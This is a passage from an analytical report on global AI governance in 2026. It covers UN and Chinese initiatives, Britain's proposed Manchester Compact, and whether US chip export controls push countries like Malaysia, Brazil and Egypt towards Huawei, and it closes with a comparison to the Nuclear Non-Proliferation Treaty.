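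In this vote, the United States lost the support of wealthy allies as well as developing countries. The European Union welcomed the panel in a statement joined by Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, and Britain supported it separately. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote. China gained goodwill simply by siding with the majority.

### New Delhi and the American alternative

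India hosted the AI Impact Summit that same month. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, led the American delegation and said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." New India Abroad (2026) reports that he urged countries to pursue "real AI sovereignty" by building on American technology. In June, Jacob Helberg of the State Department made a similar offer under the name "innovation sovereignty", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Under this approach, a country would stop trying to own every layer of the technology and concentrate on what its companies can contribute.

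Kratsios's advice to build on American technology may be good for a country that cannot afford its own chip industry, and an American data centre is more useful to a hospital than a seat in a UN discussion. But the advice depends on the supplier being reliable. In June 2026 the US government abruptly placed export controls on two of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable. A ministry that had followed the advice had no say in that decision either. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports massive disruption for foreign companies and governments that had been using the models.

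India took sides less clearly than its guest. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he hoped more than 80 countries would endorse the summit's declaration, Common Dreams reported. In the same month, India joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition. It also belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa. At a summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a statement that put the UN at the centre of AI governance. The United Arab Emirates, which depends on Washington for access to chips, also belongs to both BRICS and Pax Silica.

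### Geneva, July 2026

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), counts more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). This is among the most useful evidence on what governments want, because they had to rank their priorities. But the ranking does not separate developing countries from rich ones, and a government that puts capacity-building first may still care a great deal about safety.

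At a Brookings discussion later that month, more than one participant described the Geneva meeting as the first real opportunity for Global South governments to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The Dialogue's current mandate allows only one more meeting.

Chatham House, a British policy institute, judges in *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) that the UN process cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China. It sees more promise in technical work among other countries. Costa Rica proposed that countries adopt common definitions, risk categories and ways of reporting incidents by 2027, so that a developer in a small country would not have to prove its product safe separately in every market. Chatham House also suggests that groups of countries pool their computing power. This would help reduce idle capacity, one of the largest costs of an African data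 centre, but the members would still have to buy their chips under American rules.

China made much more use of the week than the United States did. At the AI for Good summit, held alongside the Dialogue, Capelouto noticed that the heads of the American frontier labs and the Trump officials most vocal about AI were absent. Dozens of Chinese officials and executives met ministers from countries such as Pakistan and Zambia under the banner of the "Group of Friends of Global Governance", an alliance China leads, and argued that free Chinese models could help those countries' economies. Wang Jian, who designed Alibaba's cloud business, said it was important for the rest of the world to have a choice.

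### China's organisation in Shanghai

Ten days later, on 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* reports that Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier, when he warned that "technological monopolies, controls and blockage" would reserve AI for a few countries and companies. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Any state may join. A council of members makes decisions, and a secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

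Eight more countries soon joined. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists all 37 countries in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Sixteen are from Asia (counting Russia), 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Europe. A Chinese centre estimates that they have nearly half the world's people, but more than a third of those people live in China. India, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Saudi Arabia are not on the list.

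Seven of the 37 had sponsored the American draft of March 2024: Brazil, Georgia, Kenya, Serbia, South Africa, Uzbekistan and Zambia. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and WAICO in July. Joining the Chinese body is thus weak evidence that a government has turned away from the United States.

The American chip list of November 2026 included Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, which had joined WAICO, and Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica. It also included Thailand, whose prime minister had spoken at the opening of the Shanghai conference. Washington did not list South Africa or Kenya, which had also joined WAICO. This is evidence against any suspicion in Brasília that Washington listed Brazil as punishment for joining.

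In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees WAICO as a way to move developing countries onto Chinese technology. She notes that China's earlier attempts to build such organisations have not been very successful, but finds this offer more attractive than most. She wants to see a broader range of countries sign up before concluding that it is working.

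### What has China delivered?

In Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, AI application centres with six regional organisations (including the African Union and ASEAN), and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2026). None of these promises includes chips or a sum of money.

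The training is modest. The Group of 77 has 134 members, so 5,000 places over five years come to

$$\frac{5{,}000}{134 \times 5} \approx 7.5$$

places per country per year. Egypt alone wants 30,000 AI specialists by 2030. The weather system could do more good per dollar, since a flood warning helps people who will never use a computer, and it needs few chips in the country that receives it.

Most evidence of delivery comes from China. Wang and Jiang, researchers at a Chinese university centre, write that global governance of AI has been moving from principles to institutions, capacity-building and projects since the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Brookings reports that at the 2026 conference, China's planning agency published a collection of successful AI applications in more than 20 countries, along with an action plan whose eight areas include "intelligent computing". Because a government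 selected these successes itself, the collection is evidence that some projects exist, but not of how many failed or who paid for them.

AI models are the one thing China has clearly delivered. Its companies publish the weights of models not far behind the best American ones, and anyone can download and adapt them. Such a model is more useful to a Tanzanian start-up than a place at a seminar, and Beijing cannot take back a copy once it has been downloaded. But running a large model takes a server full of advanced chips, and Li himself named the shortage of chips and computing power as a bottleneck. China has few chips to spare, and those it sends abroad are sold rather than donated.

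The United States has a mixed record on the same test. In September 2024, the Biden administration and eight American technology companies announced more than $100 million for AI in developing countries. This included computing credits, which came closer to providing compute than anything Xi offered. The current administration prefers loans and sales, and directs its support to partners it trusts.

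A State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that Chinese offers begin with promises of partnership and end in dependence on Chinese infrastructure and poor technical standards. Tanzania is a good test of this claim because Chinese firms built its national fibre network with Chinese state loans, and it has since joined WAICO. Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads its ICT commission, nevertheless told Capelouto that "America leads the pack". He is developing a national model that start-ups can build on with either Chinese or American technology. Cameroon, a founder of WAICO, is piloting a model for its civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Two officials' accounts are limited evidence, but they suggest that both countries can still choose American technology.

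### China's own export controls

Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI. China's own export rules also interpret national security broadly. Since 2020 Chinese companies have needed permission to export certain AI technologies, including the recommendation algorithms behind apps such as TikTok. In April 2025 Beijing began to require licences to export seven rare-earth metals, and magnets containing them, to any country. By June carmakers in Japan, Europe and India were warning that they might have to stop production.

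In October 2025 China adopted the method it condemns in the American foreign direct product rule. It announced that a product made abroad would need a Chinese licence if certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value. Officials would review sales for advanced chips case by case. The following month, Beijing suspended this rule for a year as part of a deal in which Washington suspended its rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

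China's rare-earth rules have trouble meeting the same tests as the American controls. No third country had a say in them. An Indian carmaker had to wait for a licence to buy magnets that its Chinese competitor could order without one. China called the rules a matter of national security and then traded part of them away. Its best defence is that it was retaliating and would have had less reason for such controls if Washington had not started first. That may explain the restrictions on sales to the United States, but it doesn't explain those on sales to India, which had done nothing to provoke them.

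Foreign access to China's open models, its most valuable contribution, may also be at risk. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, also writing in DigiChina, cites media reports that Beijing might restrict it, though she could not tell whether the motive was safety or fear of losing know-how. Schaefer adds that companies spending heavily on training will be tempted to charge for their models. Xi reaffirmed his support for open source in July, so for now the models remain available. If that changes, a country that chose them for independence could keep its old copies but would need Beijing's permission to get new ones.

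### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an agreement of a different kind. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the forum of the largest economies, in 2027, and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
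- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The principle behind all four is that humans must always keep control over AI. Xi said almost the same thing in July, when he called for AI to always be "under human control". Arcesati noted that this was his first known reference to losing control of AI in particular, but she doubts that Chinese leaders mean the same thing by it as safety researchers do. Still, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Judging by their public positions, the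 United States looks harder to persuade than China.

Burnham's proposal offers other governments the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. That would help a country with few specialists judge a model before adopting it. The proposal does not mention chips, compute or money for developing countries. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa belong to both the G20 and WAICO. They do little frontier development, so the guardrails would barely restrict them, but they have spent two years at the UN asking for capacity-building. If the final text offers none, they can point out that China's does, even if China's amounts to seven or eight training places a year.

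## Do chip controls push countries towards Chinese suppliers or change whom they trust?

As far as public reporting shows, no foreign government had openly bought Huawei's AI chips in place of American ones by early December 2026. Malaysia, Egypt and Brazil have considered it. In Malaysia, and probably in Brazil, the discussions began before the United States required a licence for ordinary purchases of American chips. Chinese AI models have spread much further than Chinese chips, but American companies, which face no chip controls, use them too. Public opinion of the United States and China has changed a good deal, though the main surveys can't show how much of the change is due to chips.

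### What the critics predicted

Two Washington think tanks criticized the Biden administration's worldwide quotas soon after it published them. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argued that about 150 countries would not accept being cut off, and would instead build supply chains designed to stay outside the foreign direct product rule and form closer technology ties with China. It named Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates as capable of doing this. It also warned that American chip companies would lose sales, and with them some of the money that pays for the next generation of chips.

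CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted a slower change. Countries facing chip caps would first try to join the favoured group. If that failed, they might drift towards China or work together on a "Third Way", mid-level technology good enough to reduce their dependence on Washington. CSIS also expected more use of open models, because the rule controlled the weights of powerful models only if they were unpublished. But it conceded that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term, and put the company one to two generations behind in performance and manufacturing.

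The quotas never took effect, so nobody can test these forecasts directly, but the four countries that Brookings named offer a rough check. The UAE's leading AI company dropped its Chinese hardware, India and Israel joined the American-led coalition Pax Silica, and only Brazil is known to be negotiating with Huawei over AI chips. Critics of the quotas could fairly reply that Washington had withdrawn them by then, so the countries no longer had that reason to leave American suppliers.

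The licence requirements of 2023 and 2026 did take effect, so they are a better test. A purchase from Huawei would support the critics if the buyer had wanted American chips but chose Huawei because of a US rule. It would be weaker evidence if the buyer could have bought Nvidia chips without a licence.

### Malaysia considers Huawei twice

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips by 2026. Bloomberg reported that her office withdrew the remarks the next day without explaining why. The trade ministry then said that the project belonged to a private company, Skyvast, and that the government had neither developed nor endorsed it. Huawei said that it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

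The announcement came six days after the Trump administration dropped the quotas and warned that using Ascend chips could break US law. Planning must have started earlier, when the quotas were still due to take effect, so the quotas may have encouraged the project. The warning probably did more to end it, though neither government has said so. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, cited the announcement as evidence that China was ready to supply whatever the United States would not.

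Malaysia considered Huawei chips again in 2026. Bloomberg's sources said in September that the government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for a sovereign AI programme worth 2 billion ringgit, or about $494 million (Stan 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, which is meant to keep sensitive government data in the country (Telecompaper, *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*). The government had not signed anything, and the number of chips was unclear.

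In September 2026, a Malaysian-owned company did not need a US licence for Nvidia chips. The AI project's budget would have paid for nearly 10,000 of Nvidia's B200s, at about $50,000 per installed chip. So neither US licensing rules nor a lack of money forced Malaysia to consider Huawei. A person familiar with the government's discussions described any decision as purely commercial, according to Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, but a government that wanted to avoid offending Washington would say the same.

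The critics could still be partly right about this case. Bloomberg had reported in July 2025 that the Commerce Department was drafting a licence requirement for Malaysia and Thailand. A ministry planning a system to last five years or more had good reason to want a supplier that the department could not cut off, even while American chips were freely available. Comparing dates alone would miss a government that turned away from a supplier because it expected a restriction.

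The November restriction strengthened Malaysia's reason to buy from Huawei, but Malaysia had not announced a supplier by early December. It was also negotiating with Washington, and buying from Huawei would have meant buying the chip that US officials had singled out.

### Brazil's state IT company

Serpro, the Brazilian federal government's IT company, has finished testing Huawei equipment and is negotiating to install it in the government's digital infrastructure. Machado da Costa (2026) reported this in *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* on 3 December, two weeks after the US licence requirement for Brazil took effect. The timing alone does not show that Brazil was responding to the rule.

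The timing makes it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. Neither Serpro nor Huawei is known to have said when the tests began, but if it were, Serpro, a state company, would have had to obtain, install and test the equipment and open negotiations in little more than two weeks. Other evidence points to an earlier start. *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) reports that Huawei was already studying in June whether to use its newest chips for cloud services in the region. In October, *Serpro prepara rede nacional de data centers* (Queiroz) described Serpro's plans for a 12-megawatt data centre in Brasília, equipped for AI chips and liquid cooling. The construction project appears to date from 2024, judging by its reference number in Serpro's purchasing plan.

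Huawei was already a supplier in Brazil. A week before Washington announced the rule, Capital Digital's *Soberania digital* listed it among the foreign companies behind Brazilian public services, alongside Amazon, Google, Oracle and Microsoft. The article criticised dependence on all of them, and contracts too opaque to show who controls what. For a government worried about this, adding Huawei spreads the risk but does not remove it.

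The US rule may still affect the outcome. Before November, Serpro could have used Huawei's offer mainly to bargain over price. Now it can also use Huawei as a fallback if a licence is refused or late. If Serpro signs a contract with Huawei in 2027, the critics can reasonably claim that the rule contributed, though they would need the minutes of Serpro's meetings to show that it was decisive.

### Egypt gets two offers

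Egypt is a better test because it has needed US licences for advanced chips since November 2023. In August 2026 a tender document showed that Huawei had bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government within twelve months. The bid included 1,408 Ascend 950 chips for training models and another 600 Ascend chips for two clusters to run them, according to *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026). The data centres would reportedly be used for the armed forces, surveillance and the civil registry.

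The bid was small in computing terms. Huawei's published plans give the 950 about 8,000 TPP, roughly half of an H100, so even if all 2,008 chips were 950s the total would be

$$\frac{2{,}008 \times 8{,}000}{36{,}000} \approx 446 \text{ B200s}$$

or about 1,000 H100s. This agrees with Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026), which puts the bid at a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips. Under the 2025 quota rule, a single Egyptian buyer could have ordered more than that each year without it counting towards the national limit.

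The State Department nevertheless began assembling a rival bid with Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. President Xi visited Cairo in early September. After he left, Egypt's technology minister met American data centre developers, and Egypt soon announced a $1 billion AI data centre that would use Nvidia technology (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*).

Lee gives the capacity as 200 megawatts, but Williams (2026), in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*, says that what appears to be the same project will start with 20 megawatts. At about $50 billion per gigawatt, $1 billion would pay for 20 megawatts, so 200 is probably a later goal. Twenty megawatts could power about 10,000 B200s, which would provide more than twenty times the computing power in Huawei's bid.

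It is unclear whether Egypt used Huawei to get a better offer from the Americans. A credible outside option, meaning what a country can still obtain if it refuses a supplier's terms, improves its bargaining position even if it never takes it. But Cassava, the African company that will operate the new data centre, had listed Egypt among its planned sites in 2025, well before Huawei's bid became public. The Nvidia project also appears to be separate from the government tender, for which Egypt does not seem to have named a winner. Huawei could still supply the Egyptian state while Nvidia supplies the commercial market.

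The Gulf states had the money to switch suppliers but did not. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand small numbers of an older Ascend chip, the 910B, but had not completed a sale. Lee counts dozens of agreements between Chinese technology companies and Saudi or Emirati partners since 2018, mostly for surveillance and smart cities. The largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture with SenseTime, a facial-recognition company. By comparison, the 35,000 Nvidia chips that Washington licensed for Humain alone would cost about $1.75 billion with their servers and networking.

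| Case | Did a local buyer need a US licence for Nvidia chips then? | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, May 2025 | No | Minister's office withdrew the announcement |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia, 2025 | Yes | Bought Nvidia chips under licence |
| Egypt, August 2026 | Yes | Announced a separate Nvidia project, no known winner of the tender |
| Malaysia, September 2026 | No, though officials had reason to expect one | No supplier announced |
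| Brazil, December 2026 | Yes, for two weeks | Serpro still negotiating |

Across the five cases, interest in Huawei does not closely follow the licence requirement. Malaysia considered Huawei's Ascend chips when it could buy Nvidia's freely, and the Gulf states turned Ascend down even when they needed a licence for Nvidia's. However, five cases are too few for a statistical test, and companies keep many negotiations secret.

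### How many chips could Huawei export?

Huawei's output limits how far countries could switch to Chinese suppliers. The US export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them within China. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026. Kessler had an interest in a low figure, because it made the controls look effective. Huawei's figure was a plan, and the company may have missed it.

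Numbers of chips also overstate what Huawei can offer, because each one does less than Nvidia's best:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | In H100s | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 12,500 | 0.8 | 2025 |
| Ascend 950 | 8,000 | 0.5 | 2026 |
| Ascend 960 | 16,000 | 1.0 | 2027, planned |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 | Already on sale by 2025 |

The 910C scores higher than the newer 950 because it joins two processors in one package. TPP also doesn't measure memory, which Huawei has improved, or software, where Nvidia has a long lead. The 960 is expected on the market in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), and would roughly match a chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022.

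If Huawei did make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, they would equal

$$600{,}000 \times \frac{12{,}500}{15{,}800} \approx 475{,}000 \text{ H100s}$$

If it exported a tenth of them, the world outside China would receive about 47,000 H100s' worth of computing power, slightly less than the 2025 rule would have allowed a single middle-tier country. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official who favours the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

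Even a tenth may be generous, because Chinese companies want these chips themselves. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Huawei's Eric Xu said in autumn 2026 that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China. Patrick names Alibaba and ByteDance among the buyers of the first Ascend 950s. Chips sent to Cairo leave fewer for Chinese AI companies, and US restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit how many Huawei can make. American policy therefore gives some third countries a reason to buy Chinese chips but also makes those chips scarce.

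Even a small export programme could matter politically. A tenth of 600,000 chips would supply about thirty bids the size of Egypt's. Most governments need modest systems for tax records, translation and public services, and Beijing might accept some sacrifice at home to win those contracts. A government that builds such a system on Huawei's chips and software will find it expensive to change later. The capacity figures are therefore strong evidence that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in Johor's giant data centres, but much weaker evidence that it could not equip thirty ministries.

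Huawei can also serve foreign customers without selling them chips. On 30 November 2026 it opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to customers outside China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). The launch came eleven days after the American rule took effect, but Huawei had announced the timetable in September. Renting lets customers try the chips without rebuilding a data centre around them. Renting does not increase the total supply, because a chip that serves a Thai bank cannot serve a Chinese one at the same time.

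### Chinese models spread for other reasons

Chinese AI models have done far better abroad than Chinese chips. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Over the most recent year in its data, Chinese developers' models received about 17 per cent of downloads and American developers' just under 16 per cent. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model a thousand times while another may run a single copy for a million customers. But the Chinese share had risen quickly from a low base.

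Chip controls on third countries explain little of the shift to Chinese AI models. In October 2025 Brian Chesky, the head of the American company Airbnb, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models because they were good, fast and cheap. A month later AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its South-East Asian language model built on Qwen, which handled the region's languages well. Earlier versions had used American models. Neither organisation needed a US licence for chips at the time.

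Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek at two to four times the rate in other regions. It attributed this to DeepSeek being free and to promotion by partners such as Huawei. Most African countries also faced no licence requirement for chips. Microsoft sells competing products, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate a rival's success.

The same estimates contain better evidence for the critics. American AI services are restricted or unavailable in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, and many people there use a Chinese chatbot instead. DeepSeek had roughly half the market in Belarus and Cuba and more than 40 per cent in Russia. The June 2026 export controls on two of Anthropic's models gave foreign governments a stronger reason to keep a downloaded Chinese model than any chip rule had.

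Chip controls could even push companies towards American models. A Malaysian company needs chips to run Qwen itself, but only an internet connection to use an American model hosted in Virginia. If chips in Malaysia become scarcer or more expensive, the American service may become more attractive. CSIS did identify a real incentive in the diffusion rule's exemption for published weights, but the exemption had no practical effect because the rule's control on weights was never enforced.

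Controls on China itself may have contributed more. A Chinese developer that cannot get enough chips to serve customers worldwide has a reason to publish its model so that they can run it on their own chips. Developers also publish models to build their reputation, attract engineers and undercut rivals who charge, and nobody has convincingly separated these motives.

### Has trust moved?

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in an interview published on 24 November 2026 that US chip controls would not stop his country's cooperation with China. He also promised to respect American conditions on sending chips to China, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). He said Malaysia leaned towards neither country but found China easier to work with because of regional and cultural ties. He gave no sign that the controls had brought Malaysia and China closer.

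Surveys cover more people, but their questions are broader. Each year the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a research body in Singapore, surveys South-East Asians in government, business, research, civil society and the media. Its 2025 survey had 2,023 respondents and ran from 3 January to 15 February, so it was under way when Washington published the quotas. Respondents are asked which country ASEAN should choose if forced to align with either the United States or China, and how confident they are that a country will "do the right thing" for global peace, security, prosperity and governance.

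| ISEAS result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Would align with the United States | 49.5% | 52.3% |
| Malaysian respondents who would align with China | 75.1% | 70.8% |
| Confident in the United States | 42.4% | 47.2% |
| Confident in China | 24.8% | 36.6% |

Malaysian respondents strongly preferred China a year before any US rule set a chip quota for their country, and the preference weakened slightly in the survey that coincided with the rule. Confidence in both powers rose, so trusting China more need not mean trusting the United States less. These results do not show that the quotas improved America's reputation, since the respondents were not a random sample, some answered before the quotas existed, and many of the others had probably never heard of them.

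Between January and April 2025, the Pew Research Center asked nationally representative samples of adults in 24 countries outside the United States whether they had a favourable or unfavourable opinion of the United States and of China. The median was 49 per cent favourable for the United States and 36 per cent for China. In ten high-income countries that Pew surveys regularly, the American figure had fallen from 51 to 35 per cent in a year, while China's had risen from 23 to 32 per cent.

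Most of those rich countries were in the favoured group and had no chip quota. In Canada, which was also in that group, favourable opinion of the United States fell from 54 to 34 per cent. President Trump's tariff threats and talk of making Canada the 51st state are a much more likely cause than semiconductor policy. Opinion fell steeply even in countries that the chip rules barely touched, so a larger dispute could easily hide the effect of those rules elsewhere.

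None of these surveys separates the effect of chip controls from the effects of tariffs, wars and other American policy, and there seems to be no published experiment on how people in third countries react to the controls. Grossman, Manekin and Margalit's *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* (2018) offers a distant comparison. It found that the European Union's 2015 decision to label goods from Israeli settlements in the West Bank increased Israelis' hostility to Europe and their support for hardline policies. This is evidence that economic pressure can cause resentment, but the labels were aimed at Israel, whereas Malaysians are affected by a policy aimed mainly at China.

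The next ISEAS survey could come closer if it keeps its usual timing in January and February. Four of the ASEAN countries it covers joined the US licence list in November 2026, while the Philippines and Brunei did not. Researchers could compare the change in trust in, say, Malaysia and the Philippines:

$$\text{effect} \approx (M_{2027} - M_{2026}) - (P_{2027} - P_{2026})$$

where $M$ and $P$ are the shares of Malaysian and Philippine respondents who trust the United States. Anything that affected both countries equally would cancel out. A new tariff on one of them, or a clash in the South China Sea, would not. ISEAS could largely avoid that problem by showing a random half of its respondents a short description of the chip rule before asking whom they trust.

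## Can a discriminatory arms-control regime keep compliance when its fairness is disputed?

The chip rule of November 2026 is too new to show whether resentment of an unequal rule weakens compliance with it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has a much longer record. Since 1970 it has let five countries keep nuclear weapons while every other member forgoes them, and members have complained about the inequality throughout. Only North Korea has left. The complaints have done smaller harm, most clearly by leading a few countries to refuse stricter inspections.

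### What each side promised

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, and no later country can qualify. Lee and Nacht (2020) summarise the main obligations:

- The five may not help anyone else to get nuclear weapons (Article I).
- The other members may not build or acquire them (Article II). They accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, to verify this (Article III).
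- All members help one another to use nuclear energy peacefully (Article IV).
- The five must negotiate on ending the arms race and on disarmament (Article VI).

Article II is much easier to check than Article VI. Inspectors are supposed to verify a stock of highly enriched uranium every month, whereas the duty to negotiate has no deadline and no inspectors. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the duty includes bringing the negotiations to a conclusion, but it could not enforce this. The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads in 1970, 70,000 in 1986 and about 12,000 in recent years. The five nuclear-weapon states can therefore cite deep cuts when critics object that none of them has disarmed.

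*Into the bargain*, a history of the negotiations, finds that countries without nuclear weapons got some of their preferences into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because the treaty needed international consensus to be legitimate. These countries also gain security from each other's commitment not to build weapons. Argentina, for example, is safer if Brazil has no bomb, whether or not the five nuclear-weapon states ever disarm.

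### The 1995 extension

The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to choose between extending it permanently and extending it for fixed periods. This gave the countries without nuclear weapons some leverage, because they could have insisted on short renewals until the five nuclear-weapon states disarmed. They gave up that leverage in 1995 by agreeing to make the treaty permanent. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Clock Ticks Down*, recalls that the extension came with two other decisions, which strengthened the review process and set out principles for disarmament and non-proliferation, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

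Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness*, link American non-proliferation policy in this period to the end of the Cold War. While there were two superpowers, a country that refused to join the treaty had opportunities to evade their pressure. Once the United States was dominant, its campaign against proliferation became much stronger. By the standard Buchanan and Keohane set for weak states, consent given under such pressure counts for less. But more than 100 governments sponsored the proposal to extend the treaty indefinitely, and many had their own reasons for wanting it to last.

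The promises made with the extension have mostly not been kept. Diplomats finished the text of a nuclear test ban by the 1996 deadline that members had agreed to, but the ban has never entered into force, partly because the US Senate rejected it in 1999. The Middle East zone has not been created either. Countries that accepted a permanent treaty in return for these promises have a stronger grievance now than they had in 1970.

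### Three failed conferences in a row

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they decide by consensus. The 1980 and 1990 conferences also ended without agreement, but three in a row had never failed before 2026.

| Conference | Agreed outcome? | Main result or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Yes, on extension | Treaty made permanent |
| 2000 | Yes | Thirteen steps towards disarmament |
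| 2005 | No | The agenda and earlier disarmament promises |
| 2010 | Yes | A 64-point action plan |
| 2015 | No | A conference on a Middle East zone |
| 2022 | No | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | No | A paragraph about Iran |

Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the conference's last draft said Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told them that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward.

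Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that all three recent conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue. This counts against the idea that unfairness is destroying the review process, since none broke down directly over disarmament. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, are less willing to attribute the failure to one paragraph, and note how quickly people settled on that explanation.

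The drafts from 2026 support some of their doubts. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists language that the negotiators cut or weakened, including passages on no first use and on a successor to New START, the expired US-Russian limit on warheads. The negotiators also dropped the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons had relied on that reading of the 1995 extension.

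The New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) complained afterwards that the five had shown too little flexibility, but none of its members threatened to leave. If the United States and Iran had agreed on their paragraph, the coalition might well have accepted the weakened text, as countries without nuclear weapons have accepted disappointing texts before.

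### Iran stays in but keeps inspectors out

Iran is still a member of the treaty, but the IAEA cannot account for its most sensitive material. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. Iran has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not into the bombed ones.

The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2026. On 9 September it voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against, and either can veto Council action. Niger cast the only other vote against, so the developing countries on the board did not unite to defend Iran, whatever they thought of the treaty's inequality.

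The main worry is 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which inspectors have been unable to verify since the June 2025 bombing. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, as roughly enough for one bomb:

$$\frac{440.9 \times 0.60}{25} \approx 10.6$$

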